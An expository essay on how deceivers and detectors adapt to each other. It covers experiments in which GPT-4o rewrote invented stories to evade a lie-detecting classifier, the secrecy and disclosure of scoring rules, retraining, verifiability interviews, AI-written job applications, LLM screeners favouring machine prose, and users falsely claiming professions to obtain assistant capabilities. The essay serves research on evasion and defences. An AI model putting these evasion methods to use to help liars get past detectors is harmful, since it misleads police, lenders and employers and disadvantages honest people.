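Someone who asks a language model to rewrite a false statement seldom knows which detector will assess it. If rewriting fails without that knowledge, a police force can protect its detector by not describing it. Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps. They took 505 stories, 243 true and 262 invented, from the same collection as the 2026 rewriting experiment, and had a language model rewrite only the invented ones.

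They used two classifiers. One was a ready-made language model that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled stories. The other was much cruder and looked for 321 words and short phrases, ignoring how they fitted together.

### A rewrite for one judge, read by another

In the first study, the researchers asked GPT-4-turbo to make each invented story appear truthful to human readers, without mentioning classifiers. This cut the fine-tuned network's accuracy from 78 to 71 per cent and left the word-count classifier's at 64 per cent. In a longer instruction, they explained that liars avoid checkable details and asked for more uncheckable ones. This lowered the network's accuracy only to 77 per cent.

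The second study used a newer model, GPT-4o, which had one attempt at each version of a story. For one set of rewrites, the researchers told GPT-4o that a word-count classifier would read the story. They listed the classifier's ten most important word stems, mostly about when something happened, and gave the probability of truth that the classifier had assigned to the original. For the other set, they told GPT-4o that human readers would take detail as a sign of truth. The classifier and human judges then assessed both sets, with the humans rating only how detailed each story was.

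In the table, $d$ is the average rating of the true stories minus that of the invented ones, in standard deviations. A $d$ of 0 means the ratings don't separate true stories from invented ones.

| Invented stories | Accuracy of word-count classifier | Human judges' $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 0.30 |
| Rewritten for human readers | 63% | −0.04 |
| Rewritten for the classifier | 51% | 0.36 |

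Each set of rewrites lowered its intended judge's accuracy to chance and left the other judge about as accurate as before. GPT-4o didn't do this by changing the story, since another 244 people thought the rewrites fitted a summary of the events as well as the originals did.

Neither judge was very accurate to begin with, though. The human judges' $d$ of 0.30 on the original stories corresponds to an AUC of only 0.58. Before the rewriting, the word-count classifier flagged 80 per cent of the lies but also 54 per cent of the true stories. Afterwards it flagged 55 per cent of the lies and still 54 per cent of the true stories, so the share of lies that passed rose from 20 to 45 per cent. That is a serious loss, but a smaller one than "chance level" might suggest.

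The experiment also can't show which piece of information mattered, because GPT-4o received the word stems and the scores together and the researchers didn't try either alone. They didn't include a rewriter in the second study that knew nothing about its judge. The one writing for humans had a clear idea of its judge, but that idea was wrong for the classifier. The closest case is the plain instruction in the first study, after which the fine-tuned network missed 35 per cent of the lies instead of 20. Length also complicates the human result. The rewrites aimed at the classifier averaged 215 words, compared with about 275 for the originals, and a shorter story has less room for detail.

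Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that attacks are less effective without knowledge of the target. But in the experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, attackers who knew none of the features often succeeded once they could see the score after each try. Llama got more than half of the lies past the judge before receiving any feedback.

The two experiments used different classifiers, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much the score helped the rewriters. Pfründer and colleagues attacked ModernBERT, using stories cut to about 500 characters. In the earlier experiment, the word-count classifier withstood uninformed rewriting, and it read full stories. Perhaps almost any rewriting changes the general style that a network responds to, while a word-count classifier responds only to the items on its list, which an uninformed rewriter has no reason to change. If so, secrecy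 protects crude classifiers best. But the word-count classifier was only 64 per cent accurate with nobody attacking it, which was still less accurate than the fine-tuned network after an uninformed attack.

### Criteria, scores and examples

Keeping a rule secret directly protects only the criteria, meaning which cues count and how much. That protection can be useful, since in Kenya, showing people the formula made the standard rule's error 23 per cent larger.

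Even when the criteria are secret, people can submit something and see what happens. A judge therefore also has to limit the number of tries and reveal as little as possible about each result. Suppose a statement needs a score of 50 to pass, and a liar's second draft raises the score from 10 to 30. A liar who sees the scores knows that the changes helped and can make more of the same kind, but one who sees only "pass" or "fail" learns just that both drafts failed. Someone filing a single robbery report learns even less, while an online lender that accepts repeated applications reveals much more, even if it keeps its formula secret.

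The judge has the least control over examples of who passed, because people know their own results and can compare them. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions SCHUFA, a German credit agency with a secret scoring formula. A campaign group asked people to donate their records so that it could reconstruct the formula. The paper also quotes a warning from Hardt's original paper on strategic classification: "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem".

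### When honest people guess wrong

Partial knowledge can hurt the judge even when nobody is dishonest. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, those with a true score of 6 or more deserved approval, and nobody would raise their score by more than 2 points. A judge who published a threshold of 8 made no mistakes. Now suppose the judge keeps the threshold secret, and every applicant estimates it from their friends' results.

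| What applicants believe the threshold is | Deserving applicants who fail |
|---|---|
| 7.5 | 200 |
| 7.9 | 200 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 8.1 | 10 |
| 8.5 | 50 |

Everyone who relies on an estimate of 7.9 stops just short of the real threshold. All 200 deserving applicants between 6 and 8 fail, most of them after paying to raise their scores. Overestimates do less damage because they deter only the people for whom the imagined threshold is too far away. No undeserving applicant passes in any row.

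Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error the price of opacity:

$$\text{err}(f,\hat{f}) - \text{err}(f,f)$$

Here $f$ is the real rule, $\hat{f}$ is what people believe it to be, and err is the share of wrong decisions once people have acted on their belief. In a simulation with scores on a bell curve, the price was about 0.5 when people had seen only a few examples. As they saw more, it levelled off at about 0.3, even though their estimates of the rule were by then almost exactly right.

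They then simulated gaming on 20,222 real loan requests from the American lending site Prosper. The lender used Hardt's method, which sets a stricter rule to allow for gaming. When applicants knew the rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary rule is when nobody games (84 per cent). When applicants had to infer the rule from a handful of examples, the lender's error rate was about 9 percentage points higher. With 4,096 examples each, it was still about 4 points higher. When applicants had seen few examples, about half of the deserving ones who would have passed under the published rule failed under the hidden one.

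Prosper's records also show who knew whom on the site, so Ghalme and colleagues could work out what applicants would have learned from their contacts. One applicant would have got her loan if she had left her application unchanged. But the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, which gave her such a distorted idea of the rule that she changed her figures and was refused. Another, who had few contacts, wrongly concluded that approval would take more effort than it was worth.

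These results show that a lender does badly by making the rule stricter and then hiding it, but they don't show that secrecy is always worse. If hiding the rule stopped everyone from gaming it, the lender could use the ordinary rule and get the same 84 per cent. A judge who knew that everyone believed the threshold was 7.5 could also set it there. But a judge who conceals the rule usually doesn't know what people believe it is. The simulation also counted applicants as deserving if Prosper's own system had rated them a good risk, not if they had repaid a loan.

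Wrong beliefs about a hidden rule won't be spread evenly. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021) points out that people learn mostly from others in their own community, so some groups know more about the rule than others. Regulators often require lenders to apply one rule to everybody, so lenders can't compensate groups that know less.

Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, found that unreliable information can do most harm to the people who find it easiest to change their cues. The cost model from the Kenyan study shows how this can happen. If each unit of a cue is really worth $b$, but people act on an estimate that is off by a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average gain from responding is

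$$\frac{b^2-\sigma^2}{2c}$$

where $c$ is how hard the cue is to change. With $b$ at 1 and $\sigma$ at 2, people lose 0.75 on average if $c$ is 2, and 1.5 if $c$ is 1, because those who find it easier go further in the wrong direction. The gap grows without limit as the information gets worse. It stays bounded if people know that the information is unreliable and respond less to it.

Hiding a rule that keeps changing causes another problem, because people may prepare for an old version. Universities, for example, often publish the cut-off scores of previous years. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models a judge who is still learning the right rule while applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules. Each rule has a fraction $\gamma$ of the weight of the one that came after it. In some cases, hiding the current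 rule multiplies the number of mistakes by about $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. This result assumes the worst possible sequence of applicants, so a real university would probably do better.

### When the judge gains by telling people more

The loan simulation treated every change as gaming. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) considered the case where some changes make people better at the job. In their model, a firm wants to hire talented applicants and looks at two cues. One is a skill that raises productivity and takes talented people less effort to acquire. The other is simply more common among talented people, and anyone who knows about it can copy it with almost no effort.

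While the rule is secret, talented applicants can rely partly on the second cue to set them apart, so they put less work into the skill. Once the firm publishes the rule, everyone copies that cue and it becomes useless, so talented applicants have to acquire more of the skill to stand out. If this is much easier for them than for other applicants, the firm can tell the two groups apart. If it is only slightly easier, both groups acquire the skill and the firm hires both, but it may still gain because the average recruit is more productive.

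The firm can therefore have *more* reason to publish its rule when the secret cue predicts talent well, because that is when talented applicants have the least need to work on the skill if the rule stays secret. In most cases where the firm prefers to publish, applicants would prefer secrecy, because publication makes them do more work for the same job.

A judge may do best by revealing only part of the rule. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, suggest that a technology company could tell candidates which topics the interview will cover without giving the questions. In one of their worked examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only people with at least 1.9 are qualified. Approval is worth 1, and raising a score costs 1 per point. The best published threshold is 2, but everyone who starts at 1 or above can reach it, so the judge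 is right only 55 per cent of the time.

Suppose instead that applicants know the threshold is either 1.8 or 2, and think 1.8 is nine times as likely. Someone at 1.5 will go to 1.8 and stop, because another 0.2 points would raise their chance by only 0.1. Someone who already has 1.8 or more will go to 2 only if they need at most 0.1 more points, which means starting from at least 1.9. The judge therefore passes exactly the qualified people.

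In this example the applicants had already narrowed the threshold down to those two values, so the judge could have got the same result by saying nothing. Partial disclosure does better than silence if applicants start out thinking a wider range of thresholds is possible. If they had also given a 50 per cent chance to a threshold of 0.5, silence would lead qualified people between 1.9 and 1.95 to stay put and fail, which the judge could prevent by ruling out 0.5. The result depends on what applicants believe. If they thought 1.8 and 2 equally likely, everyone from 1 upwards would aim for 2, and the judge would be back to 55 per cent.

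A lie detector can't gain from openness the way Wang's firm does, because nothing the liar does now will make the statement true. It can still gain if honest people find the cue easier to produce than liars do. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an interview method called the Verifiability Approach, which looks for details that someone could check, such as a named witness or a card payment. It still works when interviewers explain the reasoning to everyone, because honest people can then supply such details, while a liar who names a witness risks getting caught. That protection depends on the risk of a check, which software that reads only the wording doesn't create, and a language model can add a witness's name as easily as any other word.

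### What European law makes judges disclose

Operators in the European Union are not entirely free to keep their criteria secret. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets strict conditions for decisions that software makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*). In many of these cases the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

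That phrase doesn't oblige a lender to publish its formula. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court said that she must be able to understand which of her data the check used and how, and that a complicated formula on its own would not be enough. A company can meet this requirement by explaining how different data would have changed the result. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh that claim against the customer's interest in an explanation. Each explanation covers only one person's decision, but people can collect and compare them, as they can with other examples.

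These rules may change. The EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 that would lighten the duty to inform people in low-risk situations, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). That position isn't law, and The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the original proposal would also make it easier for companies to justify automated decisions.

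The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their use and classes many that assess trustworthiness as high-risk, which makes them subject to testing, record-keeping and disclosure duties. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists employment, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses affected, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds biometrics and migration. The Act's separate transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*.

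| System | Treatment under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detectors for police, migration or border authorities | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that screens or ranks job applicants | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit scoring of individuals | High-risk, except for detecting financial fraud | 2 December 2027 |
| Emotion recognition at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
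| Emotion recognition elsewhere | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| | Operator must tell people that it is in use, with an exception for criminal investigation | 2 August 2026 |

The Act uses "emotion recognition" to mean inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A kiosk that checks a traveller's expression for guilt could fall under both this category and the one for lie detectors. A program that reads only the text of a robbery report doesn't count as emotion recognition, but it can still be high-risk as a police lie detector.

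Under the high-risk rules, suppliers have to tell the organisations that buy a system how accurate it is and how to interpret its output. Organisations that use such a system to make decisions about people generally have to tell those people. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of these rules requires an operator to publish the weights or the threshold. Under the exception for financial fraud, software that looks for dishonest loan applications can be exempt from the high-risk duties that apply to ordinary credit scoring.

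Systems already on the market when the duties begin may have longer to comply. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists deadlines of August 2030 for public authorities' systems and 31 December 2030 for components of certain large EU databases. A police force that buys a lie detector before December 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before the high-risk rules apply.

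## Who gains as deceivers and detectors adapt to each other

A police force that uses the same lie detector for years gives people time to find ways around it. The simplest response is to retrain the detector on recent cases, but people then adapt to the new version. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied where this cycle leads. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. In their first example, which involves no deceit, a bank charges a borrower more interest because it expects a default, and the extra interest makes default more likely. Gaming a detector is another example, because people change their behaviour in response to it, which changes the cues it learns from in retraining.

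### Retraining on the latest cases

Let $\theta$ stand for the settings of a rule and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the cases people produce in response to it. Retraining chooses the next settings by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\ \ell(z;\theta)$$

where $\ell$ measures error on a case $z$. In other words, the judge picks whichever rule would have done best on the cases that the last rule produced. Retraining settles if it reaches a rule that is already the best one for the cases it produces.

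Suppose police use a detector that passes any report with enough details. True reports average 40 details and lies average 16, both with a standard deviation of 8, and the two are equally common. The best threshold is halfway between the averages, at 28. Once liars learn the threshold, they add enough details to raise their average halfway from its natural level of 16 to the threshold. Each year the police move the threshold to the new midpoint between the two averages, while honest people report as before.

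| | Threshold | Average details in a lie | Liars who pass | Honest people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before liars adapt | 28 | 16 | 7% | 7% |
| After they adapt | 28 | 22 | 23% | 7% |
| First retraining | 31 | 23.5 | 17% | 13% |
| Second retraining | 31.75 | 23.9 | 16% | 15% |
| Settled | 32 | 24 | 16% | 16% |

The threshold settles because each change is a quarter of the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general result. If $\varepsilon$ measures how far the cases move when the rule changes by one unit, each retraining changes the rule by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times the previous change, where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe the shape of the error measure. When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, the changes shrink toward zero.

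The police may be no better off once the adaptation settles. In the table, retraining catches some of the liars who had learned to pass, but it more than doubles the false alarms. The overall error rate is 16 per cent, slightly higher than the 15 per cent if the police had left the threshold at 28, and the gap would be much wider if honest reports outnumbered lies.

Retraining can also make a detector switch back and forth between the same signs without any lasting gain in accuracy. Suppose the police judge reports by one of two signs, an exact time or a named street, each of which appears in 80 per cent of true reports and 30 per cent of lies. Either sign sorts 75 per cent of reports correctly. Liars then start including whichever sign the detector uses, until it is as common in lies as in true reports, but make no effort to include the other. The detector's accuracy falls to 50 per cent.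 The other sign still works in the latest reports, so the police switch to it, and the liars do the same. Every year the new detector scores 75 per cent on last year's reports and then 50 per cent in use. Tossing a coin for each report to decide which sign to use would be more accurate, at 62.5 per cent, as long as liars prepare only one.

Perdomo and colleagues found both patterns in a simulation based on 18,357 real credit records. The simulated borrowers could alter three of the ten features, including how many credit lines they had open. Retraining settled within a few rounds when those features were hard to change, but did not settle when they were easy to change.

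As the earlier example of the lender with two cues showed, retraining can settle on a rule that isn't the best available. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, analyse a simple model in which a rule affects both the average and the spread of the data. If each shifts by half a unit for every unit change in the rule, retraining settles on a rule with twice the error of the best one. With a fixed number of new cases per round, retraining never quite settles, because each round also reacts to chance variation in the last batch. Kabra and Patel show that a judge can correct both problems by penalising extreme settings or big changes from one round to the next. To set the right penalty, the judge needs to know a good deal about how people respond.

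These results assume that the same rule always produces the same response. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) drops this assumption because some groups get the information and resources to respond sooner than others. A judge who retrains soon after changing the rule may therefore be fitting it to whoever responded first.

Retraining also requires knowing the truth about each case, which the police often never learn. Even a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans.

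### Looking for the disguise

A detector that can't tell whether a statement is a lie may still be able to tell that a language model rewrote it. In the experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, simple classifiers identified almost all of the language model's rewrites as rewrites. Whether this helps to catch liars depends on how many honest people use the same tools.

In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace for short-term jobs, introduced a button that writes a cover letter for a specific job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that 64.6 per cent of the workers with access used it at least once. It wrote 16.8 per cent of all the letters in their data, and employers couldn't tell which ones.

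Detecting machine-written text becomes less useful for identifying dishonest applicants as more honest ones use language models, even if nobody tries to defeat the detector. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants, 500 are dishonest, and 80 per cent of those use a language model. If 17 per cent of the honest applicants also use one, a perfect detector of machine writing flags 400 dishonest people and 1,615 honest ones, so about a fifth of those flagged are dishonest. If half of the honest applicants use one, that share falls to 8 per cent. If 80 per cent do, it falls to 5 per cent, the same as in the whole pool, so a flag gives no information about honesty.

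Cui and colleagues call current detectors of machine writing error-prone and unreliable. Suspicion alone can still change how people read. According to *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learn that applicants are using language models place more value on good letters written by people. That gives applicants a reason to hide a model's help, and recruiters still have to guess which letters people wrote themselves.

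### Details that someone could check

Asking for evidence that is hard to fake avoids this problem. For spoken and written statements, the best-studied version is the verifiability approach. In *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (2014), Nahari, Vrij and Fisher tested it on 38 people's written statements. The approach starts from what *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* calls the liars' dilemma. Liars believe that detail makes a story convincing, but an investigator might check any false detail. Liars can avoid this risk by giving details that nobody can check.

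The investigator counts only details that can be checked: what the person did with or in front of someone they name, what a camera recorded, and what left a trace such as a receipt or a phone call. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* contrasts a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen with one who says she was on the number 25 bus.

*Verbal Lie Detection* reports a meta-analysis of 14 studies in which liars gave fewer checkable details than honest people, by 0.42 standard deviations, slightly below the 0.49 given earlier. Liars did not give more *uncheckable* details than honest people across the 28 comparisons that *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* describes, although the theory predicts that they pad their stories with such details.

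Asking for checkable details widens the gap between honest people and liars, since honest people have more to add. In *The verifiability approach*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher told half of 44 mock criminals and 43 innocent people that checkable details mattered, then had them all write statements. According to the paper's subtitle, this made lies easier to detect.

Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026), in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, repeated the test with 410 people in Italy. About half had had COVID-19 and the rest said they hadn't. Everyone wrote an email asking a doctor for a sick-leave certificate, and the second group had to make the illness up.

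| | Checkable details | Share of all details |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, told about checking | 10.96 | 48% |
| Lying, told about checking | 2.32 | 18% |
| Honest, not told | 4.66 | 27% |
| Lying, not told | 2.37 | 28% |

Liars who knew about the method wrote longer emails than liars who didn't, but none of the extra detail could be checked. Among people who hadn't been told about the method, the share of checkable details didn't distinguish liars from truth-tellers.

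The gap between the first two rows is about four standard deviations, nearly ten times the usual figure, so the set-up probably explains part of it. People who had been ill could remember real tests and contacts. The liars had no certificate to gain and may not have tried very hard. Nobody checked the details, so a liar who invented a doctor's appointment would have scored as well as someone who had been to one. Ribatti and colleagues mention earlier experiments, by Boskovic and others, in which people feigning illness, once warned, invented checkable details and wrote more than the honest participants.

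Inventing a witness is risky only if someone tries to contact them, so the verifiability approach looks easy to defeat when it is used to score text. It is much stronger as a way of deciding what to investigate, although investigation will also miss some lies. Harvey, Vrij and colleagues, in *Applying the Verifiability Approach to insurance claims settings*, point out that claimants can add a false item to the description of a real event. If a claimant falsely says a laptop was in a bag, for example, the witness and receipts can still confirm the rest of the account.

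### Questions, records and histories

A judge can also ask for evidence that someone can't produce by writing.

| Evidence | What one more deception takes | What one more check takes | Honest people it may shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live questioning | Answering unexpected questions with no chance to revise | Staff time for every person | Nervous people and poor speakers of the language |
| Records sent by a bank or employer | An accomplice, or control of someone else's account | Very little once the link exists | People paid in cash |
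| A long history of conduct | Months or years of good behaviour, or somebody else's history | Almost nothing | Newcomers |

Live questioning lets the interviewer choose questions to bring out differences between liars and truth-tellers. *The Efficacy of Using Countermeasures in a Model Statement Interview* explains that researchers began designing such interviews because the ordinary signs of lying are so faint. But the time needed for each interview doesn't fall as more people are checked.

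A record is hard to fake only if it comes directly from whoever keeps it. An applicant can alter a bank statement before uploading it. People can also manufacture or borrow histories. The man with the 30 SIM cards worked for months before he took the lender's money, which few people would do for a small sum, so long histories usually deter small frauds better than large ones.

### When everyone can write a good letter

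Job applications show what happens when a signal stops requiring effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price, and used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before such models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and the workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job. This met Spence's condition that able workers find the effort easier.

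Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted who would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

Cui and colleagues studied 5.8 million applications in two fields on the same site. Access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a reply from the employer by 5.2 per cent, though this estimate is fragile. Across all applicants, the link between a well-tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52 per cent. Employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with the tool, so people who wrote careful letters without it also lost much of the benefit. Experienced employers adjusted most.

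Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, and the link between these scores and employers' replies strengthened by 22 per cent. The scores are harder to fake, but they may be a poor guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible characteristics explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. Good newcomers also have no reputation to show.

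Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using the earlier data, then removed the proposals from the model to see who would gain if employers could learn nothing from them.

| | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | up by less than 1% |

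Able workers tend to ask for more money, so they do badly once price is the main thing employers can compare. Employers hire less able workers but pay them less, and the two effects roughly cancel out. These results come from a simulation of a complete loss of information. Real effects have been milder so far. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the months after the tool appeared. Still, the simulation shows that a faked cue may harm an honest competitor while the judge it fools loses almost nothing, which gives that judge little reason to pay for a better detector.

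Most of these applicants were gaming the cue rather than lying, using a button the site provided. Effort still had some value. Most workers sent the machine's draft almost unaltered, but a given worker's applications were more likely to lead to an offer when the worker had spent longer editing them.

### When a model reads what a model wrote

Employers who receive more letters than they can read may pass them to a language model, and these models tend to favour their own writing. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs from before the spread of language models and had several models write a new opening summary for each one, based on the rest of the CV. Each model then chose between its own summary and the person's. After adjusting for measures of quality, the larger models' bias towards their own summaries was between 67 and 82 per cent, where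 0 would mean no preference. The three models compared with human readers tended to choose their own summary even when the readers thought the person's was better.

Some of this "self-preference" may be a general preference for machine-written prose. When given the choice, GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. A general preference would explain much of the result, and it would favour anyone who uses a model, whether or not it is the employer's.

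In a simulated shortlisting, applicants who wrote their CVs with the employer's model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Xu and colleagues cut this bias by 17 to 63 per cent with simple measures, such as telling the model to ignore where a CV came from. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) lists AI-polished prose among the changes to a CV that make screening results least stable.

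The advantage shrinks when the scoring model has more information. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write letters for 500 pairings of a candidate with a job, and nine of them score the letters out of 10. When the scoring model was given only the letter, the most favoured writer gained 0.45 points and the least favoured lost 0.53. When it was also given the CV, the largest gain was 0.12. Strong candidates scored 2.25 points above moderate ones on their CVs alone, so which model wrote the letter affected scores far less than the candidate's record did.

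In the least fair combination of writers, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker one because of the model each had used. Every evaluator tended to give lower marks to letters from the small models that people can run free on a laptop, and these came last overall. Pagan and colleagues didn't include letters written by people, so the penalty for writing your own letter when the employer's model also sees your CV remains unmeasured.

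### Faces, documents and claimed professions

Records and histories are useful only if the judge knows whom they belong to. The identity check is therefore a good place to attack, particularly when it happens online and the person supplies both a picture of their passport and a video of their face. Image-generating software can now help fake either. The deepfake experiment by Mamede and colleagues suggested that a fraudster's success then depends largely on how many fakes they can try.

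Limiting attempts therefore helps detectors a lot. If each try has a 10 per cent chance of success and the tries are independent, someone with twenty tries gets through 88 per cent of the time and someone with three gets through 27 per cent of the time. But the limit has to apply to the person, because someone who can generate another passport can get around a bank's limit of three tries per passport.

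People also lie to AI assistants about their profession to get help that the assistants would otherwise refuse. Some developers now reserve certain capabilities for people or organisations whose identity they have checked. Passing an identity check under false pretences is harder than typing a false claim, and doing it again after a ban is much harder, because the developer can recognise the person. But an identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do, so it stops impostors better than it stops real professionals with bad purposes. It also excludes honest users who lack the right documents or don't want to share them.

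### One more deception, one more check

Whether someone bothers to deceive a judge depends on what an attempt is worth:

$$qG-(1-q)L-k$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the attempt passes, $G$ is what the person gains if it does, $L$ is what they lose if it doesn't, and $k$ is the effort and expense of preparing it. Language models have brought $k$ close to zero for anything in writing. If the person also loses nothing by failing, any chance of success makes it worth trying repeatedly. A detector that cuts the success rate from 50 to 5 per cent doesn't reduce the number of successes if people respond by making ten times as many attempts.

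So the judge can often gain more by raising the other costs. Freelancer.com allows free members six applications a month and charges $8.95 a month for a hundred. That is about nine cents an application, which is trivial for a serious worker but adds up for someone who sends thousands.

Deceivers have the advantage when checking takes a lot of time. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes Galdin saying that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. Calling each applicant for fifteen minutes would take 15 hours, for a job that may pay $100. The employer can call only a few people and has to choose them by the cues that are easiest to fake.

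A judge who can punish liars doesn't need to check everyone. If a check always exposes a lie, checking a random share $p$ of claims makes lying a losing bet once

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Ignoring $k$, a false claim worth £1,000 stops being profitable on average when one claim in three is checked if a caught liar loses £2,000, or one in ten if they lose £9,000. At £50 a check, the second policy costs £5 a claim, and better prose doesn't help the liar. The approach fails when the caught liar's loss, $L$, is close to zero, as it is for a job applicant who exaggerates and doesn't hear back, or for a fraudster whom nobody can trace.

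When text becomes easier to produce, deceivers gain most against judges who only read it. Judges benefit when claims become easier to check. For example, a bank that can confirm an income directly with the employer has little reason to care how well the application is written. Retraining helps a judge who can find out the truth soon and easily, which is much truer of spam filtering than of police work.

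The amount of money at stake is largely unknown. Xu and colleagues, Pagan and colleagues, and Galdin and Silbert all simulated their hiring outcomes, and the liars in the verifiability experiments were volunteers. Ribatti and colleagues cite an estimate that feigned illness costs over $5 billion a year in medical and legal expenses, but this covers all feigning, whether it deceived a person or an AI system. An operator's records don't settle the question, because the operator records a successful lie as true. For example, a bank that lends to a synthetic person may see the loss as an ordinary default rather than as fraud.

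An insurer or a police force could estimate the share of false claims among those its software had passed by fully investigating a random sample. If 3 claims in 200 proved false, the true rate would probably lie between 0.3 and 4.3 per cent. Repeating this each year would show whether the rate was rising.
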